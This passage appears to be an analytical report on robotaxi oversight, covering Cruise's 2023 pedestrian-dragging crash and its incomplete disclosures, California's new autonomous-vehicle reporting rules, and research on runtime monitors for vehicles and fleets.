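5. One wheel was spinning on her leg, so the wheels turned at different speeds. The ADS treated this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car after about 20 feet.

The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet. The car stopped sooner only because the ADS made a second mistake, about the sensor.

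A car that has just hit a pedestrian should stay where it is until someone has checked where the person is. The ADS had registered that the collision involved a pedestrian, so a simpler rule could have kept the car still whichever side it had classified as the point of impact. The drawback is that a car following this rule would sometimes block a lane for several minutes after a minor collision. Pulling over is sensible after a light scrape, because staying in a traffic lane can put passengers in danger, as it did in Wuhan.

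A remote agent could hardly have prevented the dragging. If the car sped up and slowed down steadily, it covered the 20 feet in about 3.5 seconds. Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, told colleagues that the car had moved before remote assistance connected. In Cruise's internal review, one agent described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, and another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel found these statements only after Cruise had laid off staff in December, and one of the agents declined an interview while the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote staff saw.

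### Nine hours from the crash to the full video

The car sent Cruise a three-second clip confirming the collision at 9:29 p.m. and a 14-second clip three minutes later. The longer clip showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the Cruise car, but it ended before that car dragged her. For several hours it was the best video Cruise's staff had.

Other evidence was already available from Cruise contractors, who reached the scene at 10:17 p.m. One of them took more than 100 photographs and videos, and noticed blood and skin on the road, which showed that the car had moved after the impact. Staff normally posted such images on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but Cruise told the contractor to bring the phone in instead. The contractor believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The images reached an internal database at 2:23 a.m., and employees began opening it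 at 5:11 a.m.

The car returned to Cruise's facility at 1:30 a.m. A 45-second video that included the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody for more than four hours, until it had processed all the car's data. Without the video, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had driven forward another one or two car lengths. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a Slack channel with 77 employees. The full video appeared in the same channel at 6:28 a.m., almost nine hours after the crash.

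The recording equipment therefore worked, and the contractor understood the evidence within about an hour of the crash. The delay was in getting the evidence to people who could act on it. An automatic message at 2:14 a.m. would have saved four hours at almost no cost. Management's priorities also mattered. Staff had set up a virtual "war room" to find out what had happened and decide how to respond, but Quinn Emanuel found that they soon concentrated almost entirely on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a press statement about the Nissan. Employees later maintained that they had not yet known about the dragging.

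By the next afternoon, Cruise knew what had happened. At a meeting of senior leaders at 12:40 p.m., safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and West and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, decided against it. Cruise recalled 950 systems a month later because of the crash, so the risk extended beyond one car. The recording could no longer help the woman, but it gave Cruise a reason to stop other cars from making the same manoeuvre.

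### What officials were told and shown

Cruise met several groups of officials on 3 October. It planned to play the full video and answer questions, without describing the dragging first. The table follows the timeline in Luu's notes.

| Officials | Time of contact | What happened | When they received the full video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Wood played the video over a poor connection; nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | Not reported |
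| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | The video froze or went black at key points; nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m. | The connection failed again; nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | 13 October (DMV) |
| Public Utilities Commission | 12:30 p.m. | A Cruise employee telephoned; Cruise says the commission declined to watch the video | 19 October |
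| City transport, police and fire departments | 3:30 p.m. | Wood played the video several times without problems; officials noticed the dragging and asked about it | Watched in the meeting |

The last meeting is some evidence that Cruise's plan could work, because officials who had a clear view of the video asked questions. But the plan depended on a home internet connection and on viewers noticing a few seconds of movement in a nine-pane video. Cruise could have removed both risks by telling officials about the dragging, which would have taken one sentence.

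The DMV disputes that Cruise showed it the full video on 3 October. A forensic review could not determine which version Cruise had played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

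The written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain what they left out. Cruise filed its first report with NHTSA at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending the agency the full video, but the report did not mention the dragging. The ten-day report also left it out. The paralegal who filed that report had checked for updates first, but nobody had said to add the dragging. The 30-day report, on 2 November, was the first to describe it.

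Overseers can use a complete log only if they receive it, and the DMV did not get the full video until ten days after its meeting with Cruise. Even receiving a file may not be enough, because someone at the agency has to watch it and understand what it shows, while the company's written account directs attention elsewhere. On the same afternoon, NHTSA had both a video of the dragging and a report that omitted the dragging.

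The delay probably kept Cruise's cars on the road longer. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 days after it received the full video. If it had received the video on 3 October and taken just as long to decide, it would have suspended them on 14 October.

### The penalties

In December 2023, the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Fortune (2024) reported in January 2024 that the fine could reach $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. They later settled for $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete crash reports. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 to defer prosecution. This admission makes Quinn Emanuel's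 earlier finding about intent look too generous, or at least premature.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of GM's size. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more than the fines did, because it could not run its driverless service in California without them. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator that can withdraw a permit therefore has much more power to get information than one that can only impose fines of this size.

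### California's permits and the revised rules

A company that wants to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether the vehicles may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service.

The California DMV proposed a major revision of its rules in April 2025. Two more rounds of changes and public comment followed, the last of which closed on 5 February 2026, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The revised rules were approved on 28 April 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for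 heavy ones.

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must give the average and maximum delay between a vehicle and its remote assistants, figures that Aurora and Tesla did not give Senator Markey. The April 2025 proposal would have required a permit for every remote driver and remote assistant. The final rules require one only for remote drivers, although assistants need a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

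The table summarises what companies must report about deployed driverless cars, with the reports that apply only to testing marked.

| Event or figure | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | Same as the federal deadline | NHTSA and DMV | Federal data, and possibly a redacted state copy |
| Immobilisation | Quarterly; monthly in testing | DMV | Possibly a redacted copy |
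| Miles driven by each vehicle | Quarterly; monthly in testing | DMV | Possibly a redacted copy |
| Hard braking (testing only) | Monthly | DMV | Possibly a redacted copy |
| Stoppage event | Quarterly | Public Utilities Commission | Waymo claims confidentiality |
| Police notice of a traffic violation | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | DMV | Possibly a redacted copy |

"Possibly" reflects the wording of the DMV's rules. A company may black out confidential business information if it justifies each redaction, and the remaining text "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public records law. The DMV can see the redacted text. An outsider may have to know that a report exists and ask for it.

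### Collision reports and the 30-second recorder

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to send the DMV the full crash report that it files with NHTSA. The DMV therefore gets the same information as the federal regulator, but it also misses anything the company left out. Cruise's first two federal reports did not mention the dragging, so the DMV would not have learned of it from them.

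Each car must also have a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. This data helps explain why a car hit something, but the dragging in San Francisco came after the collision, so a recorder that met only the minimum requirement could have missed it. Cruise's car recorded more than the minimum. Requiring another minute of data after each collision would fix this problem, and would probably cost little because the equipment is already in the car.

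The rules let the DMV seek more information from a company through a preliminary information notice or a request for information. It can send a preliminary information notice in response to a credible report from another agency, the public or a publicly accessible website. The DMV can require the company to identify every incident of the same type, describe the causes, and give the software version on each car. It can suspend the permit of a company that does not answer in the time or manner specified, or that submits misleading information.

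In 2023, these powers could have helped the DMV soon after *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October. In Austin, similar powers could have let a regulator use one video of a school bus violation to demand records of every similar event in Waymo's logs. But somebody outside the company still has to notice the first incident. The company can also report only the incidents its own searches find, so a fault in how its software recognises school buses could make its answer incomplete.

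### Two definitions of a stopped car

California's DMV and Public Utilities Commission count stopped cars differently. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active travel lane after which a driverless car cannot continue driving itself, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The commission's 120-second stoppage events also include stops that end when a remote agent responds to the car.

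The commission counted 1,593 stoppage events during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, so the stop would not count as an immobilisation under the DMV's definition. Some of the others would not count either, because the cars had parked out of traffic and staff retrieved them. A resident who saw only the DMV's figures could conclude that a few dozen cars had caused trouble.

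In September 2024, before the commission adopted this definition, Waymo objected that the definition could count cars that did not need the help they received. This is a good objection if someone uses the count to judge how capable the automated driving system is. It matters much less to the drivers behind the car, who have to wait whether or not the car needed help.

The 120-second threshold can also undercount disruption. If 12 cars each block a junction for 110 seconds, one after another, they hold up traffic for 22 minutes but produce no stoppage events, while a single car that blocks a lane for two hours produces one. The total time cars spent blocking traffic would be a better measure, and companies already have to report the length of each immobilisation to the DMV in minutes.

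On the DMV's form, the company must also give the time and location, the steps taken to move the car, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on railway tracks. It must also state whether several of its cars were immobilised at the same time and blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. This question is the closest California comes to asking about a fleet's collective behaviour. It would not cover three cars stuck at separate junctions 120 metres apart, although the DMV could find them by comparing the reported times and locations.

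Both counts arrive late. Companies with deployed fleets send their immobilisation reports on the last day of each quarter, so the DMV may not receive a report of a stoppage in early July until the end of September. The DMV can still use the reports to change a rule or question a company about a trend, but not to help with a stoppage in progress.

### Waymo's confidentiality claim

When Waymo released its blackout figures, it still claimed that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports was confidential. The public therefore knows how many stoppages there were on the day of the blackout, but not how many there are on an ordinary day.

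Without those, the blackout figure is hard to interpret. If Waymo's San Francisco fleet normally has 20 stoppage events in 11 hours, then 1,593 is about 80 times the usual number. If it normally has 400, the blackout figure is only about four times the usual number, and the everyday stops deserve more attention than they have had.

Waymo has some reason to protect detailed data, because a competitor that knew the time and place of every stop might learn where Waymo's cars perform poorly or how many staff the company needs. Monthly totals for the whole city would reveal much less but still show whether stops were becoming more common. The commission could publish those totals and keep the individual records confidential.

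### Police notices

California passed AB 1777 in 2024 because traffic tickets usually go to the driver, and a driverless car has none. Since 1 July 2026, officers who see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law have been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice lists the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate, and confirms that the automated driving system was driving.

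The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. An officer who believes the car put someone at risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. If an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, they must also send a copy directly to the DMV within 72 hours of the incident. This copy matters after the Cruise case because the DMV does not have to rely on the company to forward the notice.

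Police notices are the only regular reports in this system that can reveal an unflagged driving error when the car neither crashes nor stops. A car that drives smoothly through a closed lane does not appear in the other reports, but an officer who sees it can write a notice. The DMV can then demand sensor data and video from the company.

Notices will miss most violations, though, because officers see only a small share of driving. If officers saw 1% of a fleet's violations and wrote notices for half of those, there would be one notice for about every 200 violations. The rule requires an officer to have "observed" the violation, and it is unclear whether watching a recording from a school bus counts. If it does, cameras like Austin's could lead to many more notices.

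The notice carries no fine under the DMV's rules. It serves mainly as evidence to support a request for information or a restriction on the permit. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area, roads or hours without suspending the whole service, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. In November 2026, for example, it banned Waymo from driving on freeways but let it continue on other streets while it fixed the problem.

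### Instructions from an emergency scene

The same law covers emergencies. Since July, companies have had to certify that they have a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and that trained remote staff answer it within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must also be able to reach those staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

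Digital Policy Alert confirms that these provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, so they did not apply when a San Francisco employee spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo during the blackout, more than 100 times the new limit. The rules require certification that staff can answer in time, but no regular reports of actual answer times. A monthly list of the slowest calls would let the DMV check the certification before the next emergency.

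Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which marks an area that the cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet, but the rules set no deadline for the cars to clear the area. A car travelling at 25 mph covers more than a kilometre in two minutes, so it could enter and cross a small fire scene before the instruction reached it.

Geofencing is still an improvement over telephoning about one car at a time, because one message can redirect a whole fleet, even if the ADS has not recognised the fire engines or the police tape. But it depends on the mobile network, so a car that had lost its connection, as Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan may have done, would not receive the instruction.

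### Hard braking and other events without a crash

The hard-braking report reveals more about individual driving decisions than any other report in California's rules. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, a company must report each time its ADS brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) or more. The report includes what the ADS had detected, such as a vehicle or a pedestrian, or "no recognized object". A cluster of hard-braking events with no recognised object could reveal a software fault before it led to a rear-end collision.

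This requirement is in the testing rules. A company applying to deploy must submit its braking events from the previous 12 months, but the deployment rules do not require regular braking reports afterwards. The DMV could therefore lose this information just as a fleet grows from a few test cars to thousands. The company would still report on any cars it continues to test under a separate permit, but those cars might use different software or drive on different roads.

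Braking data would also miss many of the departures described so far. The cars passed school buses and drove into closed lanes because the ADS failed to stop or stay stopped, and a failure to brake does not create a braking event. To find those cases, a company would have to compare its cars' movements with independent information, such as lists of road closures or the locations of school buses.

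### Federal, British and United Nations rules

The main American reporting rule is NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, last revised in June 2025. It covers crashes in which an ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and many lesser ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the data, but a company can ask it to withhold the written description of a crash. The order also covers crashes to which a robotaxi contributed without touching anyone, for instance by braking so that two other cars collided. It does not cover decisions or interactions that ended without a crash. If NHTSA rescinds the order, California will require companies to keep reporting to the DMV on the June 2025 terms.

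Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further on paper. It makes it a crime for a company to withhold required safety information or to give false or misleading information, which would fit Cruise's conduct well. It also requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, not only their crashes, and to publish an annual report. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. But the Act leaves many details of what companies must record and share to later regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Until those regulations are complete, it is unclear whether a company will have to keep records of ordinary decisions or of how its cars affected each other.

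United Nations Regulation 157 already requires cars to record some events that don't involve a crash, but it covers only automated lane-keeping systems, which mostly drive on motorways and need a person ready to take over. The car must record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that drove into a closed lane without detecting a problem might record none of these. The UN's vehicle-rules forum had scheduled a vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. Drafts of that regulation would require companies to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems. Even if the vote went as planned, the regulation would probably not take effect before early 2027.

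No current rule appears to require a record of how one robotaxi's movement affected another when nobody crashed and no lane was blocked. The chain of reversing Waymo cars near Second Street would not appear in any of these reports. As a small first step, California could add to its police notices a requirement that the company list any of its other cars within 50 metres at the time, along with their software versions. The company has this information in its own records, but an officer at the roadside usually doesn't have it.

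## Software that monitors vehicles and fleets

Most of the reports California requires begin with a crash, a stopped car or a police officer who happened to be watching. A runtime monitor, if it works, could flag a departure sooner and without a witness. Some runtime monitors check radio messages. Others check what a car has detected, whether it can still finish its trip, or whether its planned path looks sensible.

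### The Connected Dependability Cage

Engineers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have been developing a design called the dependability cage since 2018. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two monitors in the car and a control centre elsewhere. Both monitors concentrate on perception, the part of the automated driving system (ADS) that turns sensor data into a list of objects.

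The function monitor checks a written requirement: a majority of independent perception models must confirm each nearby object before the car uses it. It works like this:

1. Several machine-learning models, which use different sensors, each produce a list of objects with their types and positions.
2. The monitor calculates a "safe zone" around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It ignores objects outside the zone.
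3. It compares the remaining objects by type, distance and size, using tolerances that engineers have set through a hazard analysis.
4. If one model disagrees too much with the others, the monitor raises a safety flag, starts a recording and has the car leave that model's output out.

The safe zone limits alarms. Lidar usually covers a longer and wider area than a camera, so comparing every object would constantly produce harmless mismatches.

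The anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the training data. One of its methods is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests something new. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie, which the monitor should flag even if the training data contained plenty of ordinary cyclists. The car would then switch to a simpler form of perception that groups lidar points and fits shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This method gives the car less detail but does not depend on training data.

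*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a control centre where an operator takes over responsibility when a car cannot resolve a problem. The centre has four driving modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving and emergency stop. In one scenario, a rubbish bin narrows the road and the car stops because the bin is inside its safe zone. The operator looks at the live video and switches the car to limited autonomy, which lets it pass with a smaller safety distance. The operator has to keep watching until the car is through, then confirm that it can return to full autonomy. In another scenario, leaves cover a camera, and the operator asks a postman at the scene to wipe it.

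The mode-switching logic is simple enough for software to check every state it can reach, so engineers can prove that the car is always in one of the four modes. But the safety argument relies on the delay between the car and the centre being negligible, and engineers can't prove that the operator will choose the right mode. The design also needs a lot of staff time, because an operator watching one car squeeze past a bin can't give full attention to another.

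### Two staged scenes in a parking lot

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. To test the function monitor, they attached a picture of a car to a box and put the box in the road. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the lidar model found a few points and no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop.

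Stopping for a box is reasonable, but the car had only two perception models, so a majority vote could not settle which one was right. The test showed that the monitor can detect a disagreement, but it did not test the voting.

To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The training data had nobody in that position, so the monitor flagged the scene, and the car stopped and recorded it. The engineers retrained the perception model with the recording. On the second run, the model recognised the person, and the monitor did not flag the scene or trigger an emergency stop. This is a good demonstration of learning from an alarm, but it used the same kind of scene twice. The model might still fail to recognise someone lying at a different angle or in the dark. Once the monitor no longer flags the scene, the person's safety also depends on the ordinary driving software braking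 for them.

The paper describes this as "extensive vehicle testing", which seems overstated. It gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the engineers did not test the switch to the simpler form of perception. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), an earlier account of the project, left a quantitative evaluation to future work. The 2026 paper does the same and lists tests on public roads as the next step.

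### Commands that are safe but spoil the trip

A car can avoid every collision and still go somewhere it shouldn't. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) proposes a monitor for such cases. The monitor receives the checkpoints the car must pass, its destination, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if every predicted step is safe and leaves the car able to complete the trip.

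Suppose a robotaxi has enough charge for 30 minutes of driving and is 20 minutes from its depot. It receives a command to take a 15-minute detour that would leave it just as far from the depot. The detour itself may be safe, but the car would finish it with 15 minutes of charge for a 20-minute drive. An ordinary collision monitor would accept the command, while this monitor would reject it and make the car stay in its lane and slow down.

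Tsai and Hariri tested the idea only in simulation, using a program called highway-env. They inserted faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up too much fuel. They ran each of six configurations 108 times.

| Configuration | Trips completed | Trip faults detected | Runs entering a restricted area | Fallback actions per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
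| Trip rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety, with prediction | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, which switches to a simpler controller | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Tsai and Hariri's monitor | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The collision monitors were bound to score the three zeros because they had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. The fairer comparison is with the monitor that had the trip rules but did not look ahead. It detected 41% of faults, but cars using it completed no more trips than a car with no monitor, probably because it often detected faults too late. Looking one step ahead raised completed trips to 52% and looking four steps ahead to 72%, but looking further added almost nothing.

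Detection alone was also not enough. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri examined, the car had already begun its fallback action. Twenty-four of those runs involved a failure of basic driving safety. A monitor can reject a bad command, but the car still needs a better action to take, and slowing down in dense traffic was often no better.

In runs without any faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of good commands when looking four steps ahead. If a car received one command a minute, that would be a wrongful rejection about every 12 minutes. The rate rose to 11% at six steps and fell to 2% at eight, which is hard to explain except by chance. The averages in these results are all multiples of a sixth, so each may come from as few as six runs.

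A smaller experiment used a driving program that had learned by trial and error. In 36 runs each, it completed 28% of its trips without the monitor and 75% with it. So the benefit does not seem to be limited to one kind of driving software, at least in this simulator.

This kind of monitor could have helped when the seven Waymo cars entered the closed freeway lanes on 18 May, which could be described as driving safely into a restricted area. But somebody would first have had to mark the closures, as with any avoidance area.

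### A language model that ranks plans for remote staff

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a design from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs, gives remote staff a reason to check a car that hasn't requested help. Each car sends a server a short message containing the lane lines and other map features, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and the car's planned path. A language model then describes the scene, evaluates the plan and scores its urgency. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is an immediate danger.

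Each message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for a set of raw camera images, which would make it much cheaper to receive data from every car in a large fleet. The description should also save time by helping staff who switch between cars understand each situation quickly.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on 1,982 plans from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives by human drivers. They created bad plans by replacing a driver's real path with a different type of path, for example accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafted the correct answers, and people checked and edited them.

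The main measure was the intervention failure rate. A score counted as a failure if it was lower than the human-checked score or more than two points higher.

| System | Input | Intervention failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FleetAgent | Compact message | 12.12% |
| GPT-4o | Written description | 13.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | View from above | 13.83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Written description | 15.14% |

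The gap between FleetAgent and GPT-4o is about 30 plans, which chance could explain if the two error rates are treated as independent samples. FleetAgent was also trained on 12,754 examples of this exact task, while Qwen received only a few examples in its instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison.

The bigger problem for oversight is that the failure rate combines urgency scores that are too low, which could leave a dangerous car unattended, with scores that are too high, which waste an agent's time. An operator would need a separate rate for each error before deciding how many staff to hire, but the paper gives only the total.

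FleetAgent took 4.41 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 65 mph travels about 128 metres in that time. This is too slow to prevent a sudden mistake on a freeway, but it could be fast enough when a car keeps driving down a closed lane for a minute. Checking a whole fleet would also take a lot of computing. Checking each of Waymo's estimated 1,590 moving cars every ten seconds would require processing 159 requests a second. At 4.41 seconds each, that would occupy about 700 processors handling one request at a time, although processing requests in batches should reduce the number.

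All the scores come from recorded drives and artificial plans. The researchers measured network delays on real 5G connections in a laboratory, but no car, fleet or remote employee has used FleetAgent in a published test.

### Why an accurate monitor can be mostly wrong

None of these tests provides a false-alarm rate per mile on real roads, so the rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, and has one true departure per 100,000 miles, or 40 a week. Suppose also that a monitor catches 99% of these departures and raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles. Staff would then receive about 40 real alarms and 4,000 false ones a week, so only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

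| Departures caught | False alarms | Real alarms a week | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1 per 1,000 miles | 39.6 | 4,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 1 per 1,000 miles | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 1 per 10,000 miles | 39.6 | 400 | 9% |
| 99% | 1 per 100,000 miles | 39.6 | 40 | 50% |

Because departures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more here than the last few percentage points of the detection rate. Raising a monitor's detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch less than one additional departure every two weeks.

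Whether 4,000 false alarms is too many depends on what response each one requires. If a person spends five minutes on every alarm, reviewing them all would take about 337 hours a week, or two people on duty around the clock. A company of Waymo's size could easily pay for that. It would be harder for the reviewers to stay alert when 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

If each alarm made the car stop, as in the cage's parking-lot tests, the same monitor would cause more than 570 unnecessary emergency stops a day, some of them on fast roads with other vehicles close behind. I would accept a fairly high false-alarm rate in a monitor used to choose which logs to review, but an automatic stop needs a far lower one or a much narrower trigger.

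### Grouping alarms by place, version and cause

Staff can rank road sections by their number of alarms instead of judging each alarm separately. Suppose the fleet's roads are divided into 20,000 sections of equal traffic, and the 4,000 weekly false alarms fall on them at random. The average section would have 0.2 false alarms a week. Across the whole network, a section would get five or more in a week by chance only about once every 22 weeks. If seven cars entered the same closed lane and each set off an alarm, that section would go to the top of the list.

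In practice, false alarms would cluster too. A lorry with a photograph of a car on its side might park in the same street every day and set off hundreds. Grouping the alarms still helps, because a reviewer can dismiss them together and engineers have one cause to fix. The reviewer has to work out why one street produces so many alarms, which is easier than judging whether each of several hundred clips shows a mistake.

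Grouping by software version is useful after an update, but it can miss a serious fault when the monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose a new version drives 400,000 miles in a week and has ten times the usual departure rate. The monitor would raise about 440 alarms, compared with 404 at the usual rate. The count normally varies by about 20 either way, so engineers could easily overlook the difference.

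The same fault becomes obvious when engineers also group alarms by cause. Suppose school buses are involved in 1% of false alarms and in all of the new version's extra departures. Engineers would expect about four school-bus alarms from those 400,000 miles but would see about 40. They can group alarms this way only if each alarm's record includes the location, the software version, the check that failed and the objects nearby.

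Grouping alarms only finds mistakes that happen more than once. If a single car misreads an unusual junction, its alarm remains one among 4,000. A group also takes time to form, so grouping protects later cars but not the first few.

### What the monitors would miss

A function monitor can check only the requirements someone has written. *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, guidance by the Oxford researcher Gadd, lists an incomplete rulebook as one cause of deviations. The cars on Second Street followed their honking rule, and no rule seems to have covered honking at other Waymo cars at 4 a.m. The cage would have detected no fault if the cars' perception models agreed about the reversing car, and Tsai and Hariri's monitor would have detected none because each car could still reach its parking space.

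Gadd's other main cause is a difference between the training data and the real world, which an anomaly monitor is designed to detect. The monitor doesn't need a rule for each situation, but how unfamiliar a scene is doesn't reliably show whether the car is driving correctly. A street parade might set off an alarm even if the car handles it well, and a car could illegally pass a stopped school bus without setting one off, because the scene is ordinary. Repeated retraining makes more scenes familiar, whether or not the car drives correctly in them.

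Faults shared by the monitor and the driving software are harder to fix. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier function monitor in a laboratory with a stationary model car. The monitor correctly reported a disagreement when one sensor detected a wooden dummy in the safe zone and the other did not. But its algorithm returns "consistent" if neither model lists any object, so it would not distinguish a row of cones that both models missed from an empty road.

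Using different sensors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the 2024 test, the camera and lidar models both used the same kind of object detector, YOLO Nano, so they might have shared some weaknesses. The cage's 2026 version could use more varied models, and the simpler lidar method would be more independent still. But the cage switches to that method only if the anomaly monitor first detects a problem.

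FleetAgent is especially exposed to shared faults because its language model receives only what the car has already detected. If the ADS misses traffic cones, the message omits them and the planned path looks fine. The message also lists positions and movements, but the paper describes no field for a bus's stop arm or a police officer's hand signals. Sending a camera image whenever a large stationary vehicle is nearby would help identify the stop arm, but would require transmitting more data.

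All three designs check one car at a time, so they would miss a problem that shows up only across a group of cars. Fifty cars turning round in the same cul-de-sac could each pass. The cage's control centre displays several cars, but neither paper describes a check that compares them. Counts across the fleet, such as Waymo's alert on the number of requests about dark signals, can catch some of these problems, but somebody still has to choose what to count.

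A missed departure may also leave less evidence. Aslam and colleagues cite 426 gigabytes of sensor data per kilometre for Waymo's cars. At that rate, 4 million miles a week would produce about 2.7 billion gigabytes, far too much to keep, so the cage starts recording when a monitor raises a flag. This collects known problems efficiently, but engineers would have no such recording of problems that both monitors missed. Saving a small random sample of ordinary driving as well would give them some chance of finding those.

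### How developers use monitors

There is little public evidence about what developers do in practice. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, surveyed people who build autonomous systems, but only 34 answered the questions on runtime monitoring. The answers date from April to June 2019. Space was the most common industry among respondents, and only 9% of those who named their industry worked on cars.

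The most common method was checking that values stayed within set ranges, at 29% of answers, compared with 21% for checking requirements and 16% for checking that an action had the intended result. When a monitor found a violation, the most common response was to notify a human operator, at 30%, followed by handing control to one, at 20%. These are probably shares of all answers, since respondents could choose several and the percentages add up to roughly 100%. With so few respondents, differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful.

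I would not use these numbers to describe a robotaxi company in 2026. Only 12% of the components in the survey used machine learning, and range checks suit a spacecraft's temperature sensor much better than a car's decision about whether a lane is closed. Still, about half of the answers relied on a person to deal with the violation. That works for one spacecraft with a team on the ground, but a fleet with thousands of false alarms a week would need a way to sort alarms before people handle them.

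A more recent survey of 91 machine-learning practitioners, *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), found that monitoring creates extra work because staff have to learn, configure and maintain the tools. The survey covers many industries, but the problem probably applies to fleets too. A new release can change what a car detects and how it drives, so engineers may have to adjust a monitor's tolerances with every update. If they loosen the tolerances to stop false alarms, they should replay old departures to check that the monitor still catches them.
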